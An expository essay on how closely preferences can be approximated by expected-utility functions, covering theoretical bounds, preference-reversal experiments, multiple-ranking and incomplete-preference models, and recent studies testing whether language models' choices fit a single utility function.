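| Prizes | Reduction, original bound | Reduction, improved | Independence, original bound | Independence, improved |
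|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 2 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.134 | 200 | 0.269 |

For three prizes, even the improved bounds are larger than necessary. By definition, u is exact for mixtures of the best and worst prizes, so an error can arise only when we mix in the middle prize. The gap is therefore below ε = 0.02 under either axiom.

### What a small gap is worth

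Because u and ℓ never differ by more than δ, someone whose preferences follow u loses at most 2δ by choosing according to ℓ. Suppose δ is 0.04, and ℓ values two gambles at 0.61 and 0.60. She picks the first, although u might value it at only 0.57 and the second at 0.64. She would then lose 0.07, which is as bad for her as a drop of 7 percentage points in her chance of the best prize. If the two values of ℓ had differed by more than 0.08, ℓ would have ranked the gambles as u does. If one of the options is a certain prize, she can lose at most δ, because u and ℓ agree about that option.

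But a small δ guarantees little if one prize is far better than the rest. Suppose an experimenter adds a $1 million prize to an experiment with prizes of $4,000, $3,000 and nothing. If a participant finds a sure $4,000 as good as a 1% chance of the million, then u and ℓ both give every gamble over the original prizes a value between 0 and 0.01. The gap for those gambles therefore cannot exceed 0.01, even if she violates independence badly in choices among them.

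Chambers and Echenique illustrate a small violation with a version of prospect theory that produces the common ratio pattern for Kahneman and Tversky's gambles. Raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% ranks it above the 20% chance of $4,000, so the reversal disappears. This adjustment removes the inconsistency only for these four gambles.

An ε of 0.02 is also too small for the theorems, even for these prizes. In this model, a sure $3,000 is as good as a 93.7% chance of $4,000. A 25% chance of $3,000 should therefore be as good as a 23.4% chance of $4,000, but it is only as good as a 19.8% chance. With a 70% chance of $3,000, the equivalent chance of $4,000 should be 65.6% but is 58.2%, so ε must be above 0.07. Chambers and Echenique also plot the weight that the model gives to each chance of winning the best prize, and find that it differs from the chance itself by at most 0.1. But the weight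 rises with the chance, so ranking these gambles by either one gives the same order.

The size of the gap also does not determine which choices it affects. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) gives axioms under which a gamble's value is its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on the probabilities and is zero when a prize is guaranteed. One axiom requires that if two gambles offer the same prize with the same probability, replacing it with the same new prize in both leaves the preference between them unchanged, as long as the new prize differs from the other prizes. Another requires that when two gambles have the same probabilities, the one with better prizes is preferred.

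This model can also produce the common ratio pattern. Let $4,000 have a utility of 1, $3,000 a utility of 0.78, and nothing a utility of 0. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 when the chances are 80% and 20%, in either order, and 0.055 when they are 75% and 25%. The sure $3,000 is then worth 0.78 and the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.75, so the sure $3,000 is preferred. But the 20% chance of $4,000, worth 0.15, is preferred to the 25% chance of $3,000, worth 0.14. When someone with these preferences chooses between two gambles with the same probabilities, the penalties cancel and expected utility predicts her choice perfectly, so the 2δ limit would greatly overstate the error.

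### Unknown probabilities and large stakes

Chambers and Echenique consider bets that pay different amounts of money in different states of the world, with no stated probabilities. They define u as the sure amount that a person finds as good as the bet, and compare it with v, the bet's average payment under some set of subjective probabilities. They assume that she would value a bet at its average payment if she knew the probabilities. Independence requires the average of two bets to be worth the average of what each is worth. The relaxed axiom allows an error, whose size may depend on the two bets.

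Their proof uses a method that mathematicians developed to answer a question Stanislaw Ulam asked in 1940, whether a function that nearly satisfies an equation must be near one that satisfies it exactly. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*, D. H. Hyers gave a partial answer the following year. He showed that if f(x + y) never differs from f(x) + f(y) by more than ε, then there is exactly one function g that satisfies g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) and never differs from f by more than ε.

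Hyers constructed this function by repeatedly doubling the input and halving the output. Setting y = x shows that f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). Likewise, f(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of f(2x)/2, and so on. The gaps total at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε, so the sequence f(x), f(2x)/2, f(4x)/4, … converges to a number within ε of f(x). The limit satisfies the equation exactly because the bound on the error in the equation halves at each step, approaching zero.

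We find someone's subjective probabilities by looking at how much very large bets are worth to her. Suppose a bet that pays $100 if it rains is worth $45 to her, and bets that pay $200, $400 and $800 if it rains are worth $95, $195 and $395. The value per dollar of payout rises from 0.45 to 0.475, 0.4875 and about 0.494. If it keeps approaching 0.5, her subjective probability of rain in v is 50%, and the $100 bet is worth $50 under v, which is $5 more than it is worth to her.

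Chambers and Echenique add up the errors in a similar way in their third theorem. They repeatedly double the stakes of two bets, divide each error by the factor by which the stakes have grown, and add the results. If this sum never exceeds Θ for any pair of bets, then some v is within Θ of u for every bet. If no error exceeds $1, for example, the sum is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = $2, so some v is always within $2 of u. Errors at large stakes matter most, because the sum has no limit if the errors grow in proportion to the stakes.

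Maxmin expected utility fails the condition for this reason. It describes a person who considers a range of probabilities and values each bet using the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. A bet paying $100 if it rains is worth $40 to her, and so is a bet paying $100 if it stays dry. The average of these two bets pays $50 whatever the weather, so she values it at $50, and the error is $10. At stakes of $200 the error is $20, and at $400 it is $40. Dividing each error by the growth in stakes always gives $10, so the sum of the scaled errors grows without bound.

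No proof could get around this. To stay within a fixed distance of u at all stakes, v would have to value each dollar she gets if it rains at 40 cents, and the same for each dollar she gets if it stays dry. It would then value a sure $1,000 at $800 and a sure $10,000 at $8,000. But the failure matters less when the stakes are limited. If no bet pays more than $100, a v that gives rain a 50% probability values every bet within $10 of what she thinks it is worth. Whether that is close enough depends on what the researcher needs the function for.

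Maxmin preferences also stay the same when all payments double. Chambers and Echenique prove that preferences with this property satisfy their condition only if u and v are identical. Doubling the stakes then exactly doubles u, so the value per dollar stays the same. A person with such preferences either maximises subjective expected utility exactly or departs from it by ever larger amounts as the stakes grow.

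Some versions of a rival theory, the smooth ambiguity model, do pass. In this model, a person considers several possible sets of probabilities, calculates the bet's average payment z under each, applies a function f to each result, and averages again. Chambers and Echenique work through f(z) = √(1 + z²), which describes someone who likes not knowing the probabilities, and f(z) = z − e^(−z), which describes someone who dislikes it. Both functions approach z as the payments grow, and in both cases the person's valuation stays within 1 of the bet's average payment. The gap is largest for a bet that pays nothing in any state. The probabilities make no difference to that bet, so the largest gap exaggerates the effect of not knowing them. Chambers and Echenique chose these examples to show that behaviour at high stakes decides whether a global approximation exists, not to suggest that people really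 become neutral at high stakes.

### Delays, groups and random choices

The doubling argument also works for delayed rewards. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every period she has to wait. Her preferences are stationary, meaning that adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which she prefers. Chambers and Echenique prove that if restoring stationarity to a person's preferences never requires changing an amount of money by more than a factor of 1 + ε, then some exponential discounter's valuations are within about the same factor of that person's at every date. Someone who takes an extra 10% off any delayed reward, but otherwise discounts exponentially, never requires a change of more than a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t periods away is worth 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value, fails the condition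 because the factor needed grows without limit.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves a similar result about groups. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a planner and the members of a group all maximise expected utility, and the planner always respects their unanimous preferences, then the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Nascimento lets the planner go against a unanimous preference if following it would lower the planner's utility by at most ε. The planner's function then differs from some weighted sum of the members' functions by at most ε/2. As with u and ℓ, ε is meaningful only on a fixed scale, since doubling the planner's utilities would double ε.

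Nascimento (2022), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, proves a similar guarantee for choice probabilities. If someone betting against a person's choice probabilities with limited stakes can make only a small sure profit, then the probabilities are near those of a random utility model, which is a mixture of rankings. We can calculate the distance directly for someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A three quarters of the time each. These three probabilities add up to 9/4, but a mixture of rankings allows at most 2. Lowering each by 1/12 gives 2/3, which a mixture can produce, so the smallest possible total change is 1/4.

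### No guarantee for cycles

Chambers and Echenique's theorems, by contrast, assume that preferences are complete and transitive, so they do not cover cyclic preferences. The stamp collector has no best stamp to put at the top of the scale, and no utility function u that an expected-utility function could be near. Results about nearly transitive comparisons, such as Fox and Sudakov's limit on the number of reversals, do not limit the distance between utility functions because they count answers.

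An experimenter cannot tell from the answers used to measure u whether the traveller's preferences are transitive. Suppose she says that three gambles are as good as a 50%, 55% and 60% chance of Cardiff, respectively. These numbers rank the gambles, even if she would choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. To find the cycle, the experimenter has to ask her to choose between the gambles directly.

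## Departures that need more than one utility function

The gap between a person's preferences and the nearest utility function shows how badly the function fits, but not why. The reason matters because averaging more answers reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose one person's stated prices for a gamble are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of $10. The average of 100 prices will usually be within $2 of what the gamble is worth to her. If another person's prices are always $5 too high, each one is typically closer to the truth than one of the first person's, but the average of 100 is still $5 too high.

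Systematic errors can arise because people answer differently depending on the form of the question, switch between rankings, or have no preference between some options.

### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to compare pairs of bets in two ways. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both pay about $3.95 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a single utility function determined both answers, the students would set a higher price on the bet they had chosen. The table shows the results for six pairs.

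| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Most never made the opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, which suggests they were not indifferent between the bets.

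Simple random mistakes cannot explain these numbers. Suppose that the safer bet is truly better for the student in a share p of cases, and that students make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic show that both error rates then drop out of the following calculation, which leaves only p:

p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29.

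But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25. The model comes closest when p is 1/2, and then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common.

In another experiment, 14 students made each choice and set each price three times, then played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. Six of them priced the riskier bet higher every time their final choice was the safer one, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later interviewed one student who had chosen a near-certain 400 points all three times over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points. He had priced the first bet at 400 every time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and prices were each fairly steady, but they contradicted each other.

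He was also vulnerable to a money pump. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change any answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove most of the reversals, but the reversals persisted.

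Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards too little, whereas a choice has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose. The possible losses affected choices but not prices.

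Cyclic preferences could also produce reversals. An experimenter can separate the explanations by offering a sure amount between the two prices, such as 450 points for the student in the interview. If he prefers the riskier bet to 450 points, and 450 points to the safer bet, his choices form a cycle. If he prefers 450 points to the riskier bet, he has overpriced that bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that reversals occur mainly because people overprice bets with a low chance of a high payoff. They attributed perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect to cycles.

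Even those cycles may partly reflect noise. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, imagine someone who values two bets equally and is equally likely to choose either, but whose choices about the riskier one are more variable. She picks the riskier bet over a somewhat larger sure sum 27% of the time, and the safer bet over that sum 7% of the time. The probability that her choices form the cycle matching the usual reversal is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or 12.6%. The probability of the opposite cycle is only 2.6%, so the noise could be mistaken for a systematic preference.

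Loomes and Pogrebna therefore repeated the choices. They offered 184 people a safer bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a riskier bet with a 25% chance of £50. They inferred each bet's value from repeated choices between the bet and various sure sums, and also asked people four times to state its value.

| | Inferred from choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
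| Average value of the riskier bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People with the usual reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

Cycles are therefore at most a small part of the explanation. In the most extreme cases, 85 people chose the safer bet all eight times, even though their median stated value for the riskier bet was above £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

A researcher could describe these answers with one function for choices and another for stated values, since both kinds of answer were quite regular. A compromise between the two would describe them less well. Averaging the two columns gives a value of about £8.50 for the safer bet and about £12.40 for the riskier one, which implies that people will choose the riskier bet, but they chose the safer one 80% of the time. Collecting more answers of both kinds would not correct this error.

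A fixed discount on stated values would not reconcile them with people's choices either. For the riskier bet, the rank correlation between the values people stated and those inferred from their choices was only 0.165, so the people who stated the highest values were often not those whose choices favoured the bet most. Loomes and Pogrebna treat neither kind of answer as the true preference, but they warn that if the same pattern applies to public goods, governments that rely on stated values may favour projects that citizens would not choose.

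### Rankings that take turns

The menu, like the form of the question, can change which utility function applies. The diner who orders steak when frogs' legs are on the menu and chicken when they aren't is answering the same question each time. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains such choices with several rankings. A set of rankings fits if, on every menu, at least one of them puts the chosen option first. The diner needs two, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for the rest.

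Another example is someone who takes the most moral option unless it would cost her too much, in which case she takes the option she likes best. If she can give nothing or $10 to charity, she gives $10. If she can also give $1,000, the most moral option is too expensive, so she gives nothing, and no single ranking of the options fits both choices.

Two motives don't always require two rankings, however. Suppose someone chooses the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise the one that is best for her. One ranking then fits all her choices. It puts the options that are moral enough at the top, in order of morality, and the others below them, in order of self-interest.

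The weakness of this approach is that it can fit any choices if it uses enough rankings. For n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough. To see why, let B be an option that the person does not choose from the full menu. For each other option, we include a ranking that puts it first and B second. If she chooses one of these other options from a menu, the ranking that puts it first explains her choice. If she chooses B, the menu must lack at least one other option, because she does not choose B from the full menu. The ranking that puts that missing option first then explains her choice, because it puts B above everything on the menu.

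With three dishes, two rankings would therefore have fitted whatever the diner ordered. There are 24 possible patterns of choice (three choices from the full menu, and two from each of the three smaller ones), and only six of them fit a single ranking. Pairwise comparisons can't test whether two rankings explain someone's choices, because any ranking and its reverse together fit every possible set of answers, including the stamp collector's cycle.

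With more options, two rankings are no longer enough for most patterns. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of patterns that can be fitted with fewer than n − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. Finding that a few rankings fit a pattern can therefore be informative, but it is hard to do. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of rankings is enough, for two rankings or more, so no known method is fast in every case.

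A few rankings may fit all of someone's choices and still have nothing to do with how she chooses. Suppose a customer always orders the second-cheapest wine because she thinks the cheapest is undrinkable. If we number four wines from the cheapest up, her choice from any menu is the highest-ranked wine available in at least one of the rankings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2. With 1,000 wines, we would need ten rankings, although her reason would be just as simple.

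Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the "crudeness" of counting rankings. They point out that the explanation of the diner's choices is convincing partly because it is easy to describe when each ranking applies. That rule also predicts what he will order from new menus, whereas two rankings without a rule often leave both possibilities open. (The mixtures of rankings that researchers fit to repeated choices are testable for a similar reason, since each ranking must apply with the same probability in every comparison.)

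### Incomplete preferences

A person's preferences may also leave some options unranked. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over gambles that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness. The person finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give the first gamble a higher expected utility and others give the second a higher one, the two gambles are unranked.

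Suppose the traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least has two utility functions. Both give Cardiff 1 and Amsterdam 0, but one gives Bangkok 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8. She prefers Bangkok to a 50% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), and she prefers a 90% chance of Cardiff to Bangkok. When the chance of Cardiff is between 60% and 80%, she has no preference, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between Bangkok and a 70% chance of Cardiff, she would have to prefer a 75% chance to Bangkok, but she doesn't.

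A single function that gives Bangkok 0.7 agrees with every preference she has. But it also ranks Bangkok above a 69% chance of Cardiff and below a 71% chance, although she has no preference in either case. An adviser who relies on it will therefore attribute preferences to her that she doesn't have.

If an experimenter insists on an answer, the traveller will sometimes report a cycle, for the same reason as the coffee drinker who had to guess between similar cups. She always prefers a 75% chance of Cardiff to a 70% chance, but has to guess when comparing either with Bangkok. Unlike the coffee drinker's preferences, hers do not fit a utility function with a threshold. She prefers a 78% chance of Cardiff to a 70% chance, and a 70% chance to a 62% chance, but has no preference between Bangkok and any of these three chances. This violates Scott and Suppes's third condition.

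Guessing can also leave her worse off. If she has a 75% chance of Cardiff, she might swap it for Bangkok and then swap Bangkok for a 70% chance of Cardiff, which she likes less than what she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any swap unless she prefers the new option. But then she will keep whichever of Bangkok and the 75% chance she already has when someone offers her the other. An experimenter who treats each refusal as a preference will find a contradiction.

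Requiring an exact price may cause similar trouble. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that it contributes to reversals between choosing and pricing. Someone who is unsure what the bets are worth to her can state any value up to £50 for the riskier bet without being obviously wrong, but no more than £12 for the safer one. If she picks a number from each plausible range, it will tend to be higher for the riskier bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic's test for random mistakes doesn't detect this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake whichever bet they prefer.

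In 2016, Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok extended the use of several utility functions to preferences that may be intransitive as well as incomplete. Their representation sorts the functions into groups. One option is at least as good as another if every function in at least one group gives it at least as high a value. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reproduce the stamp collector's cycle exactly if each pair of rankings forms a group. ABC and CAB have only A above B in common, ABC and BCA have only B above C, and BCA and CAB have only C above A.

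Such groups exist for any preferences over a finite set of options, because each comparison can have its own group. The representation describes a cycle precisely, but its existence is not evidence that the stamp collector really has three rankings in mind.

### When extra functions are worth adding

Adding functions never worsens the best fit to existing answers, so researchers should also test whether the extra functions improve predictions of new answers. For example, a researcher could use half of the bets to fit one function for choices and another for prices, then test whether the two predict answers about the other half better than a single function fitted to the same bets. But with enough data, a model may predict well only because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) therefore evaluates a model with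 two numbers.

Completeness measures how much of the predictable variation in real answers the model captures:

completeness = (error of a simple baseline − error of the model) / (error of the baseline − lowest achievable error).

It is 0 if the model predicts no better than the baseline and 1 if it predicts as well as possible. Restrictiveness measures how badly the model fits answers that people could have given but didn't. The calculation has three steps:

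1. Generate many sets of random answers that satisfy only basic requirements, such as that a higher chance of the larger prize never makes a gamble worse.
2. Fit the model to each set and divide its error by the baseline's error.
3. Average the results.

A model that can fit every set perfectly has a restrictiveness of 0. For instance, if the basic requirements allow any choice from any menu, a model with n − 1 rankings has a restrictiveness of 0 because it can fit every pattern.

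Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to 8,906 answers in which people stated the sure amount they considered as good as a gamble with two prizes. The models predicted the average answer for each of 25 gambles, and the baseline prediction was the gamble's average payoff. The mean squared error was 98.32 for the baseline, 63.75 for prospect theory, and 61.87 for the best achievable prediction. Prospect theory therefore achieved 34.57 of the possible 36.45 reduction in error, a completeness of 0.95.

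| Model | Completeness | Average completeness on random answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory with utility equal to money | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Expected utility, here with utility equal to a power of the amount of money, rules out most patterns of answers, but it fits the real answers no better than random ones. Prospect theory fits the real answers very well, but it would also have fitted most random ones fairly well. The third model distorts probabilities as prospect theory does but has no curved utility function. It predicts almost as well as prospect theory and rules out many more patterns, so the curve adds little for these gambles.

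A model's restrictiveness depends on which random answers the researcher generates. When Fudenberg and colleagues made small changes to how they drew these answers, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. It was 0.50 for a set of gambles with three prizes. The results also concern average answers, so they do not show how well either theory describes individuals.

A stricter test is to predict people's answers without fitting the model to any of them. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, drew the models' parameters from values that earlier studies make plausible and used them to predict answers from the same experiment. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted to the data, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only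 3%. With these parameters, prospect theory was far more complete than disappointment aversion and about equally restrictive. Expected utility did not beat prospect theory on either measure. Much of prospect theory's success on these gambles therefore does not depend on fitting its extra parameters to the answers it predicts.

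## Language models tested for a single utility function

Testing predictions on new data requires many answers, but people get tired and remember their earlier answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are more convenient subjects. Researchers can ask one the same question thousands of times, each time in a new session with no record of the earlier answers. The answers can still vary, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. For some models, researchers can read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" directly, so they don't need to repeat the question.

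In these studies, saying that a language model prefers A to B means only that it picks A more often than B. Researchers also have to allow for position bias, since many language models favour the first option, or the one with a particular label, regardless of its content.

### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x):

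P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1/2, for example, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

A single utility function fit the preferences of larger models better. These models were more decisive, and for the largest ones fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triads were circular, compared with 25% for random answers. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

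A cycle rate below 1% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most random triads contain options that are far apart. Suppose a language model ranks 50 outcomes but flips a coin whenever two of them are at most two places apart. Only about 0.24% of its triads will be circular on average, and the ranking will predict 96% of its answers, even though the model has no stable preference between any outcome and its nearest neighbours.

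Errors between options with similar utilities matter when researchers use the fitted function to calculate trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues used choices about saving different numbers of lives to calculate that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. They assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so small errors in utility become large errors in the exchange rate between lives in the two countries. If doubling the number of lives adds 0.2 to the utility, an error of 0.2 in the utility doubles or halves the rate.

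In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The models mostly preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and they chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

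Part of this trend reflects position bias. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For workplace tasks, a similar exclusion left no clear trend. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. But a user can deal with position bias by asking each question in both orders, while cycles among the tasks would remain.

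### Preferences that fail as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven language models work harder to bring about outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving different animal species, and adopting different policies. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

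They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each piece was an entry in a competition, and the prompt stated what outcome a sponsor would fund if the entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor would fund.

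The pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could write better when prompted to, and the judges noticed the improvement. Pieces written after an instruction to make the greatest possible effort won 76.8% of the time against pieces written without it. Pieces written when the prompt called the model "world-class" won 61.2% of the time against those written when it said "skilled". Outcomes named in the prompt could also affect the writing. When the sponsor would fund something generally harmful, the model's work won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no outcome named.

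The fitted utilities therefore predicted choices between outcomes but not the quality of the work that would produce those outcomes. This is compatible with the museum fire result, since answering an open question still involves making a choice. It is unclear whether the gap is specific to language models, because Zhou and Ackerman did not test people. A professional translator might also do equally good work whichever of two charities would benefit.

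*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which language models' stated values or preferences differed substantially from their choices in concrete situations. It also cites a third study, in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them.

### One dollar value for each item

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether answers to different kinds of questions fit one utility function. Their six language models had to judge what an imaginary user would want, as a program that books trips for people might. Each prompt included a short statement of the user's priorities, such as keeping the fare low. It then asked one of two questions:

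- What is the most the user would pay for this item?
- Given two items with listed prices, how much would the second price have to change for the user to find both offers equally good?

The items were flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If U(x) is the dollar value of item x to the user, the answer to the first question should be U(x). An offer of x at price p is worth U(x) − p, so the answer to the second question should be the value of the second offer minus the value of the first.

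The test across question types compares a model's answers about separate offers with its direct comparison of them. Suppose a model's answers imply that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $360, and up to $300 for another listed at $220. The first offer leaves the user $40 better off and the second $80, so the user would be indifferent if the second flight cost $40 more. If the model answers $100 when asked to compare the two offers directly, the two results differ by $60.

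The path test uses only comparisons between offers. If a model chooses B over A until B costs $20 more, and C over B until C costs $50 more, then it should choose C over A until C costs $70 more.

Ford and colleagues also measured the overall misfit by choosing one dollar value per item to minimise the squared misses over all the questions, much as HodgeRank fits scores to strengths of preference. They reported the typical miss as a percentage of the average price. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, and the researchers fitted separate values for each of nine combinations of item type and user. They could reject an exact fit in all nine combinations for five of the models, and in four for Qwen.

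| Model | Misfit: flights | Misfit: apartments | Misfit: hotels | Reversals across question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 2.1% |

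The last column shows how often the two question types clearly favoured opposite offers, out of 48 comparisons per model. The amounts differed significantly in many more of the comparisons, from 42% to 88%. The path test found significant differences in 6% to 69% of cases, but they were usually smaller and rarely reversed a preference.

A model's misfit is a poor predictor of how often its preferred offer changes. Qwen and GPT-5.5 have the fewest reversals, even though Qwen has the largest misfit for hotels. Claude Opus 4.8 has the most reversals but the smallest misfit for apartments. Qwen's answers might work well for a program that only has to pick between two offers, but they would not work well for one that has to negotiate a price.

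The answers about hotels fit so much worse partly because of the design. The fit had 19 adjustable values to match 38 average answers about flights, but only three to match 23 answers about hotels. If the individual errors were equally large and independent, this would raise the misfit by only about a third, so it cannot be the main reason. The hotel questions also involved much larger differences, with prices from $100 to $1,000 a night and ratings from half a star to five stars.

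Ford and colleagues assume that every dollar is worth the same to the user, which is doubtful over such a range. Suppose a traveller has $900, and her utility is the value of the room (10 for a basic room and 20 for a good one) plus the square root of the money she has left. Without a room she has a utility of 30, so she would pay up to $500 for the basic room and up to $800 for the good one. These amounts imply that the good room is worth $300 more to her. But if both rooms cost $275, she would accept a $400 increase in the price of the good one before switching to the basic one. She would therefore fail the test even though she maximises a single utility function. The results rule out one fixed dollar value per item, but not every utility function.

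### Several orderings or one

A model's choices can conflict even when every comparison asks the same question. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

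Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, which requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the larger of P(AB) and P(BC) when both are at least 1/2. In nearly every case, the violations were larger than noise around a single utility function would produce if the noise had the same distribution for every option. The choices remained significantly intransitive when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

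Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility function, however noisy, could explain the choices, because all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That claim about random utility models is true under their definition, which makes the noise independent and identically distributed across options, but it is false in general. Random utility models in the usual, broader sense can violate the condition, as can the version of Thurstone's model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each option its own variance.

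For example, suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then B beats C practically every time, and A beats B 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C practically every time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. Such violations are therefore not evidence against the fit that Mazeika and colleagues used, but cycles in the majority choices would be, because under that fit the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

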